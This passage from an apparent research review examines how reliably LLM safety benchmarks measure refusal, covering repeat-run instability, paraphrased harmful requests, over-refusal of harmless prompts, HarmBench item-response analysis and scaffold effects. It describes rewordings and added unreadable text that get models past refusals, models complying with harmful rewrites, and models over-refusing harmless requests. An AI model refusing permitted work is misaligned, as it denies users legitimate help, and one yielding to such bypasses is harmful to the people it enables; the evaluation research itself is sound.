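Other models are less consistent at temperature 0. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, also from HarmBench and AdvBench, to four smaller open models. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% did, about as large as the effect of rewording in Zhou and colleagues' study.

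Several differences between the two studies may explain this. Under Larsen's three labels, a move from refusal to partial help counts as a change, while Zhou and colleagues' safety verdict was a yes or no. When Larsen merged partial help with compliance, the average share of requests that changed label across all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging it with refusal instead reduced the share to 11.4%. The kinds of request also differed. Larsen's least stable category was requests for copyrighted text, which are not among Zhou and colleagues' four kinds of harm.

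Some of the variation came from Larsen's judge, which ran at a temperature that let its verdicts vary. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer five times to 154 of the requests, but for nine of these the judge labeled the identical answers differently. A tester who collects repeated answers from a model but judges each only once can mistake the judge's inconsistency for instability in the model.

At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% of requests changed label across five runs. A single run of Llama 3.1 matched the majority label from its five runs on 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 but only 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Running both wordings several times therefore matters most at high temperatures.

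### Paraphrases that change the request

Running a paraphrased prompt repeatedly cannot show whether it has lost its harmful meaning, because a model may answer a harmless question every time. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) found that the rewrites that seemed to succeed had often lost their harmful meaning.

Researchers used software to rewrite 97 requests from SORRY-Bench. The software replaced words with near-synonyms, added or deleted adjectives and adverbs, changed "I" to "a person", paraphrased whole sentences, or replaced one social group with another. Automatic checks rejected rewrites that were ungrammatical or unnatural. They also rejected rewrites that strayed too far from the original meaning, except those that changed the social group. The researchers sent the remaining 1,836 rewrites to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5,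 which had each refused more than 95% of the original requests.

Three safety classifiers voted on each answer and flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original but complied with the rewrite. When the researchers ran those rewrites again, about 80% of the answers still counted as compliance, so most of the results were repeatable. But when three people read the 312 cases, they found that 159 rewrites had lost the harmful intent and only 88 had clearly kept it. Many of the remaining answers were not real compliance. The model actually complied with a request that was still harmful in only 19 of the 312 cases, or 6.1%.

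In a random sample of 150 rewrites, 89% kept the harmful intent, compared with 28% of those behind the apparent failures. Both percentages can be right, because a model is far more likely to answer a rewrite that has become harmless. Suppose that 890 of 1,000 rewrites keep the harmful intent and 110 lose it, and a model answers 1% of the first group and half of the second. It will answer about 9 harmful rewrites and 55 harmless ones, so only about 14% of the apparent failures will involve a rewrite that kept the harmful intent.

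The same distortion could affect Zhou and colleagues' results, since up to 18% of their rewordings in one form had lost the intent. When they counted only the rewordings that their judge rated as faithful, Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined rate fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did not change. The effect may have been small partly because their judge checked for usable help with the original harmful request, so a harmless answer to a softened request would not normally count as a failure. In Moshood and colleagues' study, by contrast, the classifiers only chose between "refuse" and "comply", so any helpful answer would look like a failure.

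The 19 confirmed failures came from 11 (6.6%) of the 167 combinations of model and request that the researchers could test. This is within Zhou and colleagues' range of 5.4% to 13.0%, but the figures are not directly comparable because Moshood and colleagues used about 20 rewrites per request instead of four, tested newer models, and had people check only the cases that the classifiers had flagged.

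Even some confirmed cases are debatable. In one, the original prompt asked for the most offensive slurs the user could use against Black people, and Claude refused. The rewrite asked what slurs "will be used" against Asian Americans, and Claude listed some, describing the list as useful for education or content moderation. The researchers treat this as a failure, but the rewrite also removed the user's stated wish to insult someone, and a content moderator might reasonably ask the rewritten question.

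Automatic paraphrases of mathematics can be checked against a right answer, which makes it possible to measure how often they go wrong. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) had GPT-4o rephrase proven theorems in eight ways. One way was to change the logical connecting words, and people who audited 15 of these paraphrases found that seven (47%) were wrong. The wrong ones changed "if A, then B" into "A exactly when B". For example, any number that divides both a and b also divides a + b. It would be wrong to paraphrase this as "a number divides a + b exactly when it divides both a and b", because 3 divides 1 + 2 but divides neither 1 nor 2.

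The 47% is an error rate for one difficult type of mathematical paraphrase, not an estimate of how many paraphrased harmful requests are faulty. It comes from only 15 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 73%. In MathCheck, a published mathematics benchmark, the same researchers found faulty paraphrases in only four of 129 groups of questions, or 3.1%. Removing those four groups still moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth in a comparison of four models, because it had given the expected answers to the faulty questions and the others had not.

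Thomas and Thomas found these errors by looking for paraphrases that most models got wrong although they had answered the original correctly. A tester could similarly look for rewritten probes that most models answer although they refused the original. In mathematics, someone can check whether the paraphrase is true. A rewritten harmful request may no longer be harmful, or it may be an attack that works on many models. The tester can use this pattern to decide which probes to examine first, but someone still has to read them.

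Human writers can also leave out part of a prompt when they paraphrase it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested whether models abandon an answer when a user objects to it. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each kind of objection. The grader counted 0.9% of answers as abandoned with one wording and 25% to 30% with three others. Those three left out an explicit request to reconsider. When told that its friends disagreed, a model might reply that it had no friends, and the grader counted this as abandoning the answer. A second round of grading found that 50% to 99% of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model, were replies like this one that disputed the premise of the user's objection.

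### Whether the instability is specific to safety

If rewording specifically weakened a model's safety training, it should make the model answer more harmful requests without making it refuse more harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore reworded the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest in the same ways. These prompts were written by hand to sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

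Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of the harmless prompts got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in at least one other. For harmful prompts, 5% to 13% got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other. DeepSeek-V3 newly refused 18.0% of the harmless prompts and gave newly unsafe answers to 6.2% of the harmful ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro newly refused 10.0% and gave newly unsafe answers to 13.0%. Because rewording led to new refusals as well as new unsafe answers, it is hard to argue that it simply makes models less cautious.

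The comparison does not show that the two effects are equally large or have the same cause. The harmless prompts cover different topics from the harmful ones, and the researchers report repeat runs only for harmful requests, so some of the new refusals may be noise. A translation can also make a harmless prompt sound worse. If "kill a process" becomes a phrase that applies only to living things, a refusal may be sensible.

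Judging may also make Zhou and colleagues' results less reliable for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that different judges gave almost the same results for refusals of harmless prompts (a correlation of 0.990) but only loosely similar results for compliance with harmful ones (0.356).

A better test would use matched pairs, such as a request for a glowing review of the Bluebell Café from someone who has eaten there and the same request from someone who has not. The tester would reword both requests in the same way, run each version several times, and count how often the model switched from refusing to complying and the reverse. If the model started writing fake reviews but still wrote honest ones, the rewording would have exposed a safety weakness. If it also started refusing to write honest reviews, the model would be inconsistent more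 generally. Users could get fake reviews by rewording their requests in either case, but a developer who fixed the general inconsistency by making the model stricter would cause even more mistaken refusals.

Some evidence from mathematics suggests that models are sensitive to wording in general. Thomas and Thomas looked at 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer to at least one sound paraphrase for 4.7% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9%. Safety training isn't needed to explain these changes, although mathematical errors and refusals could still have different causes.

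Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied rewording on a larger set of harmless prompts. Their dataset, ParaGuard, starts with 2,000 prompts from existing benchmarks of mistaken refusals and adds five rewrites of each. Some rewrites change the register or make an alarming keyword milder or stronger. The researchers wanted to distinguish a model that refuses a whole topic from one that refuses only some wordings of a request. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but the researchers' "confusion rate" was 40.9% for Mistral and 0.4% for Qwen.

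The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that differed from similar answered prompts by more than a set threshold. Anonto and colleagues compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, which could be rewrites of other requests. They scored differences in the model's representations of the words, the probabilities it assigned to them and how predictable the text was to the model. The rate therefore does not measure the share of requests that a model refused in one wording and answered in another. Mistral's refused and answered prompts differed more by this measure than Qwen's did, but this does not establish that Mistral contradicted itself a hundred times as often.

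The rewrites may also have changed the meaning of the original prompts. ParaGuard accepts a rewrite if a model that represents sentences as numbers scores its similarity to the original at 0.60 or higher. Moshood and colleagues used the same model with a minimum of 0.85 for most of their rewrites, and people still found that the rewrites behind many apparent failures had lost the original intent. A count of how many of the 2,000 groups contained both refusals and answers, with a human check of those groups, would be easier to interpret.

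### Wording, context and who is asking

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured how often 16 open models refused three harmless classification tasks. The prompts asked how a particular kind of person, such as a Muslim or a disabled person, would label a text. The researchers used 15 of these personas and nine wordings of the prompt. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and the persona, and wording affected them least.

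That ranking is an average over 16 models, and wording that has little effect on average has a large effect on a few of them. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% of prompts overall but 39.7% of those that let it answer freely. Free answers were one of three formats used about equally often, so nearly all of the model's refusals came from them.

Adding a persona changes the question as well as the wording. A model may reasonably decline to predict what all Black people would find offensive but still rate the text itself. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B almost never refused the offensiveness task when the prompt had no persona.

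Information about the user can also change how a model treats a harmless request. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small models on 1,000 harmless prompts about subjects such as violence and crime. Three of the models refused significantly more often when an opening statement identified the user as a defence lawyer or an employee of a supreme court. Paraphrasing the statement made no significant difference, so the models were reacting to the claim rather than its exact wording.

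The size of that effect still depended on the language. The supreme-court introduction raised the Swiss model Apertus's refusal rate on prompts about violence from 2% to 32% in French, but only from 1% to 2% in German. Kucherenko and colleagues read a selection of the German answers and confirmed that the model had complied. A tester who found that an introduction barely changed the refusal rate in German could not assume the same of its French translation.

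With ordinary questions, too, it is often unclear whether new wording changes the request. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked AI models to recommend local businesses and professionals. The models never refused a request for a list. When the subject was doctors or nursing homes, they refused 64% to 84% of the time in response to two wordings that asked for advice or asked whom to trust. Someone looking for a doctor might make any of these requests, but asking whom to trust calls for a personal judgement that asking for a list does not.

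*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why models refuse some wordings of a harmless request. When a developer trains a model to refuse a harmful request, the model may also learn to associate refusal with the harmless words in it. The researchers removed the harm from training requests but kept as much of the wording as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then rewrote these harmless requests in three stages, each further from the training text.

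One version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the harmless requests before safety training and 71.4% after training on a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests. The trained model refused 70.6% of the closest rewrites, 64.3% of those from the next stage and 45.4% of the most distant. The most distant rewrites also dropped details such as the filing cabinet, so the fall from 64.3% to 45.4% reflects changes in content as well as wording. Xue and colleagues did not rewrite the harmful requests in the same three stages. Doing so would have shown whether a model that relies on familiar wording to refuse also refuses fewer harmful requests when their wording is unfamiliar.

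## HarmBench: requests moved to another setting or another kind of harm

A paraphrase of the café probe still asks for a fake review of the same café, but a tester can change the request much more. The tester might paste in the café's menu and several emails from its owner, who wants better ratings before a busy weekend, and then ask for the review. Or the tester might ask the model to reproduce a newspaper critic's review of the café in full, which replaces deception with copyright infringement. A benchmark that contained all three requests would normally average the results. That average measures a single refusal ability only if models that refuse one kind of request also tend to refuse the others.

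In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench requests to test whether rewritten probes still measure the same weakness.

### Direct, contextual and copyright requests

*HarmBench* (2024) has 400 text requests: 200 direct requests for something harmful, 100 requests embedded in a longer scenario, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Each request also falls into one of seven categories of harm, such as cybercrime or misinformation.

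The responses came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that combines five safety benchmarks. Stewart and colleagues considered four of them as measures of refusal. The average pass rate on three of these was between 92% and 94%, which left too little difference between models to analyse, but on HarmBench it was 67%. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) collected scores for six leading models, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.98 on HarmBench but were never below 0.92 on any of the other benchmarks.

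Two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rated each response on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top rating, so a refusal that included some useful detail could fail.

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) say in *HELM Safety* that they chose HarmBench to measure how well jailbreaks work. But as Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page points out, the leaderboard sends the requests as they are, while the original evaluation applied 16 kinds of attack to them and used a different judge. Stewart and colleagues' results therefore concern the plain requests.

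### One refusal ability or three

The usual two-parameter formula gives each AI model a single refusal ability, θ. Stewart and colleagues compared it with a version that gives each model three:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ_type − b))

Here θ_type is the model's ability on the item's request type (direct, contextual or copyright), and a and b are the item's discrimination and difficulty. If refusal were one trait, a model's three abilities would be nearly the same, and separating them would not improve predictions.

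Five times, the researchers hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted each formula to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They measured error with log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the formula gave to the actual result. The value of −ln(p) is 0.05 for a probability of 95% and 0.69 for a probability of 50%. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

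| Formula | Abilities per AI model | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal discrimination for all items | One | 0.330 |
| Two-parameter | One | 0.470 |
| Two-parameter, plus a minimum chance of passing each item | One | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, without labels for the type of request | Two to ten | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Equal discrimination for all items | Three, by type of request | 0.263 |
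| Two-parameter | Three, by type of request | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter | Seven, by kind of harm | 0.255 |

The main formula, which has three abilities, scored 0.258, better than the 0.322 of the best formula with one ability. The typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 72% to 77%. The improvement is moderate, but it appeared in all five rounds.

The 0.470 for the ordinary two-parameter formula should not count as evidence against a single ability. That formula can reproduce the equal-discrimination one by giving every item the same value of a, so it should fit its training data at least as well. The published fit statistics imply that it fitted that data much worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure failed. Comparing the two equal-discrimination formulas avoids this problem, and the one with three abilities still does better than the one with a single ability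 (0.263 against 0.330).

The data do not establish how many abilities there are. When the analysis did not use labels for the type of request, nearly all the improvement came from adding a second ability. Using seven abilities based on the kind of harm gave only slightly better predictions than using three based on the type of request.

### How much of the difference is copyright

Models' abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785. Ability on copyright requests correlated less strongly with both, at 0.451 for direct requests and 0.603 for contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's success on copyright items depends largely on what it memorised in training. A model that has never seen the critic's review of the Bluebell Café can't reproduce it, even if it doesn't refuse. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure memorisation.

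Other researchers have also found the copyright items unusual. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) left them out of its safety test because even fully safety-trained models did badly on them. In Larsen's study of repeated runs, requests for copyrighted text drew the least consistent responses.

Stewart and colleagues then repeated the comparison without the copyright items. Using separate abilities for direct and contextual requests still predicted better than using a single ability in all five rounds, but by a smaller margin. The log-loss was 0.278 with separate abilities and 0.293 with a single ability. This gap of 0.015 is less than a quarter of the 0.064 gap in the full set. In a typical prediction, using separate abilities raised the probability given to the actual result by only about one percentage point.

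Even this small gap is uncertain. For the single-ability formula, the follow-up used the ordinary two-parameter one, which had fitted the full set poorly. The researchers chose it because it differs from the two-ability version only in the number of abilities, but they did not report how well the two better single-ability formulas fitted without the copyright items. The evidence that copyright requests measure something different is therefore much stronger than the evidence that contextual requests do.

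### OpenAI and Anthropic models with equal scores

If HarmBench measured one refusal ability, two models with the same ability would have the same chance of passing any given item, whichever company made them. Stewart and colleagues tested this with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel-Haenszel method to compare models within three bands of overall ability. To allow for testing so many items, they simulated 5,000 sets of responses without any differential item functioning (DIF). They flagged an item only if the difference between the two companies' models on it exceeded the largest difference on any item in 95% of the simulations.

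The researchers found DIF between the two companies in 13 items when they matched models on the single overall score, but in only one item when they matched models on their ability within each type of request. In a logistic regression check, the counts were 17 and two.

One explanation is that the overall score combines different abilities. Suppose a test has 100 direct requests and 100 copyright requests. A model from company X refuses 90 of the direct requests and 50 of the copyright ones, while a model from company Y refuses 70 of each. Both score 140, so a tester would treat them as equally able. The direct items would then appear to favour company X, and the copyright items company Y. If the tester instead compares models that refuse the same number of copyright requests, the copyright items may no longer show any difference.

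But matching within a type can also hide a real difference between companies. Suppose Y adds a filter that blocks the text of well-known books and songs, and its models now pass more of the copyright items. This raises their measured ability on copyright, so the tester compares them with models from X that pass just as often without a filter. If the filter helps about equally on every item, no single item will show an unusual difference between the companies. The same ambiguity arises when a translation makes every probe harder by the same amount.

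Anchor items could separate the two explanations, but Stewart and colleagues had too few models to choose anchors confidently. They conclude that the reduction is consistent with the overall score mixing abilities but does not rule out real differences between the companies.

The fall from 13 items to one also depends on a strict threshold. With a 5% threshold for each item, Mantel-Haenszel flagged 94 items when models were matched on overall score and 50 when they were matched within types, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Matching within types therefore removed much of the difference between the companies, but probably not all of it. Some of the remaining difference may come from the judges, since one of them, GPT-4o, is an OpenAI model and may score some OpenAI answers more leniently. Results from models from the same company are also not independent.

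A comparison of closed models with openly available ones flagged no items at the strict threshold, even though the closed models had an average pass rate of 77.6% and the open ones 50.7%. This can happen because DIF compares only models of similar ability.

### Why direct and contextual items are not rewritten pairs

HarmBench's contextual items are different requests from its direct ones, not the same requests with a scenario added, so the correlation of 0.785 could reflect the scenarios, the choice of requests or both. None of these results shows that putting a request in a longer context changes what it measures.

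In the closest paired evidence from HELM Safety, Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on HarmBench prompts with and without added text that people can't read but that can get a model past its refusals. Scores fell by 25.9% on average with the added text. Llama 3 8B rose from sixth to third, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from third to sixth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.77, a rough figure with only nine models. The added text is also very different from a café owner's emails.

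To test the effect of context, researchers could add a scenario to each direct HarmBench request and turn each contextual request into a direct one, keeping any details needed to understand it. They would then give both versions of every request to the same models. The table shows what they might find, after allowing for noise, if the existing correlation were due entirely to the scenario or entirely to the choice of requests.

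| Comparison | What differs | Correlation if the scenario is responsible | Correlation if the requests are responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests with contextual requests, as they are now | Requests and setting | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Direct requests with the same requests in a scenario | Setting | 0.79 | Nearly 1 |
| Direct requests with contextual requests made direct | Requests | Nearly 1 | 0.79 |

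As with paraphrases, the design needs repeated runs and matching harmless requests. Adding a long, irrelevant introduction would show whether length alone changes the result. The judge should also assess both versions against the same description of the harm, since the scenario may change what counts as a useful answer.

Lee and colleagues combined two languages with two national settings. Researchers could test a change in the kind of harm in a similar way, by writing a direct and a contextual request for each of several harms. They could then see whether a scenario weakens a model's refusals of fraud as much as its refusals of violence.

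### Moving a request to another kind of harm

Evidence suggests that models' refusals of many kinds of harmful requests are closely related. In Stewart and colleagues' formula with seven abilities, the correlations between harms other than copyright were often between 0.65 and 0.85. A model that refuses requests about cybercrime is therefore likely to refuse requests about chemical weapons too, though the relationship is far from perfect.

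Harm labels are less reliable across benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how closely the rankings of 13 open models agreed for the same kind of harm across different benchmarks, and for different harms within a single benchmark. If the categories measured distinct traits, the first kind of agreement should be stronger.

The correlations for fraud were 0.842 across benchmarks and 0.813 within them, so this category narrowly passed. Privacy failed clearly, at 0.290 and 0.685. A model's rank on one benchmark's privacy requests therefore predicts its rank on that benchmark's other requests better than it predicts its rank on another benchmark's privacy requests. Results were similar for political campaigning and for a combined category of hate, harassment and violence.

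This may be because "privacy" covers different things in each benchmark. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by label, without requiring the requests to be alike. Judges also disagreed about borderline answers, such as an explanation of how surveillance cameras collect private information. Three of the 13 models had been altered to remove their refusals. Such models fail most requests of every kind, which raises the correlations between different harms and could make those harms look more alike than they are among ordinary models.

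### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for shared traits across a wider range of tests. They estimated each model's ability separately on each of eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. By contrast, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across ten tests of general capability.

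| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A high HarmBench score may therefore partly reflect general caution. Averaging the three benchmarks without reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores would cancel out much of the variation they share.

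The number of factors is less certain than it appears in the table. One version of a standard test for choosing the number supported three factors, and another supported two. When the researchers analysed the individual items directly, a measure that penalises complexity also favoured two. Their firm conclusion is that there are at least two abilities.

The third factor is the hardest to interpret. It groups AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions, although AdvBench tests refusal of harmful requests, as HarmBench does. Zhou and colleagues even combined requests from AdvBench and HarmBench in their study of paraphrases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the trait shared by AdvBench and Health-ORSC contextual harm. Another possible explanation, which they do not discuss, is the scoring method. According to their own list, AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight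 benchmarks that use string matching.

If both benchmarks search answers for similar phrases, their common factor could partly measure how a model words its refusals. A model that says "I can't help with that" would do well on both, while one that declines by changing the subject might do badly. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results make this plausible. Changing the scoring method while keeping the prompts typically moved failure rates by 0.155, compared with 0.099 for changing the prompts while keeping the scoring method. With 13 models, they call the comparison only suggestive.

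Other evidence suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. The abilities measured by HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, even though the two benchmarks use different judges. AdvBench and Health-ORSC share a scoring method, but their correlation was only 0.58, so about two-thirds of the variance in each is unrelated to the other. The contextual-harm factor also had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness, which would be surprising if the factor measured only wording.

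Researchers could test the explanation without collecting new responses. They could score the stored AdvBench and Health-ORSC answers with HarmBench's judge, score the HarmBench answers by string matching, and repeat the factor analysis each time. If AdvBench grouped with HarmBench whenever the two shared a scoring method, the third factor would mostly reflect scoring. If AdvBench still grouped with Health-ORSC when the same judge scored all three, the case for a separate trait would be much stronger.

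### Why MultiJail appeared to have one dimension

These results seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who concluded from MultiJail that safety is mainly one trait. The findings differ partly because the two groups asked different questions. Zhang and colleagues asked whether one pattern in the responses was much stronger than the next (the ratio was 7.37, and the threshold was 3), while Stewart and colleagues asked whether extra abilities improved predictions.

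A test made up of HarmBench's three types of request could pass Zhang and colleagues' check even though three abilities predict the responses better than one. In a long test with little noise, equal numbers of direct and contextual requests, and a correlation of 0.785 between the two abilities, the ratio used in the check would be about (1 + 0.785) / (1 − 0.785), or 8.3. Adding an equal number of copyright requests, with the correlations that Stewart and colleagues found, would lower the ratio to about 3.9, still high enough to pass.

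For the same reason, a single score can rank models well without measuring a single trait. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) estimated a single ability score for each model on each of six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. These scores ranked the models almost exactly as the ordinary scores did, with correlations of at least 0.97. But a single ability score would also reproduce the total scores on an exam that was half French and half mathematics, if students who were good at one were usually good at the other. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that safety may not be one trait.

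MultiJail's requests also differ from HarmBench's. MultiJail has no copyright category, and most of its prompts are short and plain, so it leaves out the items that stood out most in HarmBench. After allowing for overall ability, Zhang and colleagues found that responses to two requests about the same harm were barely more alike than responses to requests about different harms (average correlations of 0.027 and 0.004). This fits the HarmBench result that sorting requests by harm improved predictions very little once their type was known. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' tests cover much more, including truthfulness and harmless requests, and unsurprisingly they found more factors. Their finding that three benchmarks of harmful requests share one factor is compatible with the MultiJail results.

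The MultiJail result may also depend on the choice of models, since it rests on only 16 base models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) analyzed 18 models on safety tests for AI agents and found that the main patterns changed when Meta's models were left out. The researchers declined to infer any underlying safety factor.

Scoring could also widen the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as safe if it refused the harmful part and gave only general information. In Stewart and colleagues' analysis, the same response could fail, because passing required the top rating from both judges. The HarmBench scores may therefore also depend on how much a model explains when it refuses, and this could be mistaken for a separate ability. Stewart and colleagues did not test a more lenient threshold. Researchers would need to give both benchmarks to the same models, with the same judge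 and threshold, to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the requests themselves.

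## Safety questions with the answer options removed

MultiJail and HarmBench are hard to compare partly because their judges had different standards for a safe answer. Removing the options from a multiple-choice question causes a similar problem, because the answers then need a judge instead of an answer key. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied how safety scores change when a tester removes the options on purpose, and when the software around a model drops them without the tester noticing.

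### The same questions in two formats

In the format experiment, five models answered 220 questions from five tests, both with and without answer options. BBQ measures social bias using short passages about two people, each followed by a question that could prompt a stereotyped answer. In about half of the BBQ questions used here, the passage doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so. In the sycophancy test, a user states an opinion and the model passes by not simply agreeing. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The other two tests, MMLU (a general knowledge test) and a set of facts about AI, have little to do with safety and served as comparisons.

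| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The fall on MMLU makes sense, because a model can recognise an answer among four options even when it couldn't recall it unaided. The rise on sycophancy may have happened because a model answering in its own words can describe both views, while one picking an option must side with the user or against them.

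Hedging can't explain most of the rise in BBQ scores. On the 28 questions where the passage contains the answer, scores rose from 91.1% to 99.3%, a larger gain than on the full set. Perhaps a cautious model sometimes picks an option such as "can't be determined" even when the passage is clear.

Removing the options also changed the models' ranking on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 scored highest with options and Claude Opus 4.6 without them. But results from the main study's larger set of multiple-choice questions, shown in the last column of the next table, cast doubt on this reversal.

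| Model | Multiple choice, 70 questions | Open-ended, same 70 questions | Multiple choice, about 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 34.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 11.0% |

GPT-5.2's lead on the 70 questions may only reflect which questions were in that set, because Opus was already ahead on the larger set with the options in place. The evidence that the format affects models unequally is stronger. When the options were removed from the same questions, Opus gained 32.9 points and GPT-5.2 gained only 2.9.

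On BBQ, GPT-5.2 ranked last when the questions included answer options, at 90.0%, and tied for third when they didn't. This change in rank means little, because the open-ended version was too easy to separate these models. Their open-ended scores all lay between 97.5% and 100%, a difference of three answers out of 120.

### Two formats, two ways of scoring

The experiment's main weakness is that the scoring method changed with the format. Software extracted the chosen letter from each multiple-choice answer and compared it with the key, while a model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended answers using separate instructions for each test. If Gemini scored sycophancy leniently, that accounts for some of the 19.6 points. Gringras therefore describes the gaps as differences between two whole procedures, not as changes in how safe the models are.

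The comparison tests provide limited reassurance. The same judge gave lower scores than the answer key on MMLU, so it was not lenient about everything, but its instructions for MMLU and sycophancy differed. Three MMLU questions referred to options that had been removed, and excluding those questions reduced the multiple-choice advantage from 8.8 to 6.0 points when models answered directly. The questions on facts about AI showed almost no gap, but there were only ten, and the 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points.

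Another model reviewed 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts. No human reviewed them, and the model's review didn't cover sycophancy, where the gap is largest. A tester could remove much of the confound by having people match each open-ended answer to one of the original options, without knowing which is correct, and then scoring the matches with the original answer key. Answers that match no option would need their own category, and counting them would show how often the open format allows a response that the multiple-choice format rules out.

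### A scaffold that loses the options

Gringras ran the format experiment to help explain a result from the main study, which tested scaffolds. A scaffold is software that organises a model's work, for example by giving it tools or splitting a task into parts. The main study has 60,112 scored responses from six models, which answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. It used three multiple-choice tests (BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test) and 500 requests from XSTest and OR-Bench, 375 harmless and 125 unsafe. For the requests, a judge decided whether the model had refused.

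Two of the scaffolds barely changed the average score. One gave the model simple tools such as a calculator, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise its draft. Both lowered the average by 0.8 points, within the two-point equivalence margin Gringras had set in advance. But the critic had larger effects on individual benchmarks, lowering BBQ scores by about 7.6 points and raising TruthfulQA scores by 4.1.

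The third scaffold, called map-reduce, lowered the average from 75.9% to 68.6%, a fall of 7.3 points. It works in three steps:

1. The model receives the question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Separate calls to the same model, called workers, each answer one of the smaller questions without seeing the original.
3. A final call receives the original question, any options and the workers' answers, and chooses.

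In an invented example, a BBQ-style passage mentions a teenager and a pensioner, and the question is which of them couldn't use the payment app. The options are the teenager, the pensioner and "can't be determined", which is correct. The model might rewrite this as "Which age group has more trouble with payment apps?" A worker could sensibly answer "older people", and the final call might then choose the pensioner. This error would arise because the rewrite replaced a question about what the passage establishes with one about likelihood.

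Gringras recorded the text passed between the steps in 150 map-reduce runs. Markers of answer options appeared in the input to the splitting step in 75 runs, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. Scores fell most on two of the multiple-choice tests, by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 on BBQ. Scores on the XSTest and OR-Bench requests, which have no answer options, rose by 8.4 points.

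Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the software for the study and was also one of the models tested. Leaving it out reduces the overall fall to 5.6 points, so the result doesn't depend on including that model.

### Putting the options back

To test whether the missing options were responsible, Gringras added them to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions this way. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were correct.

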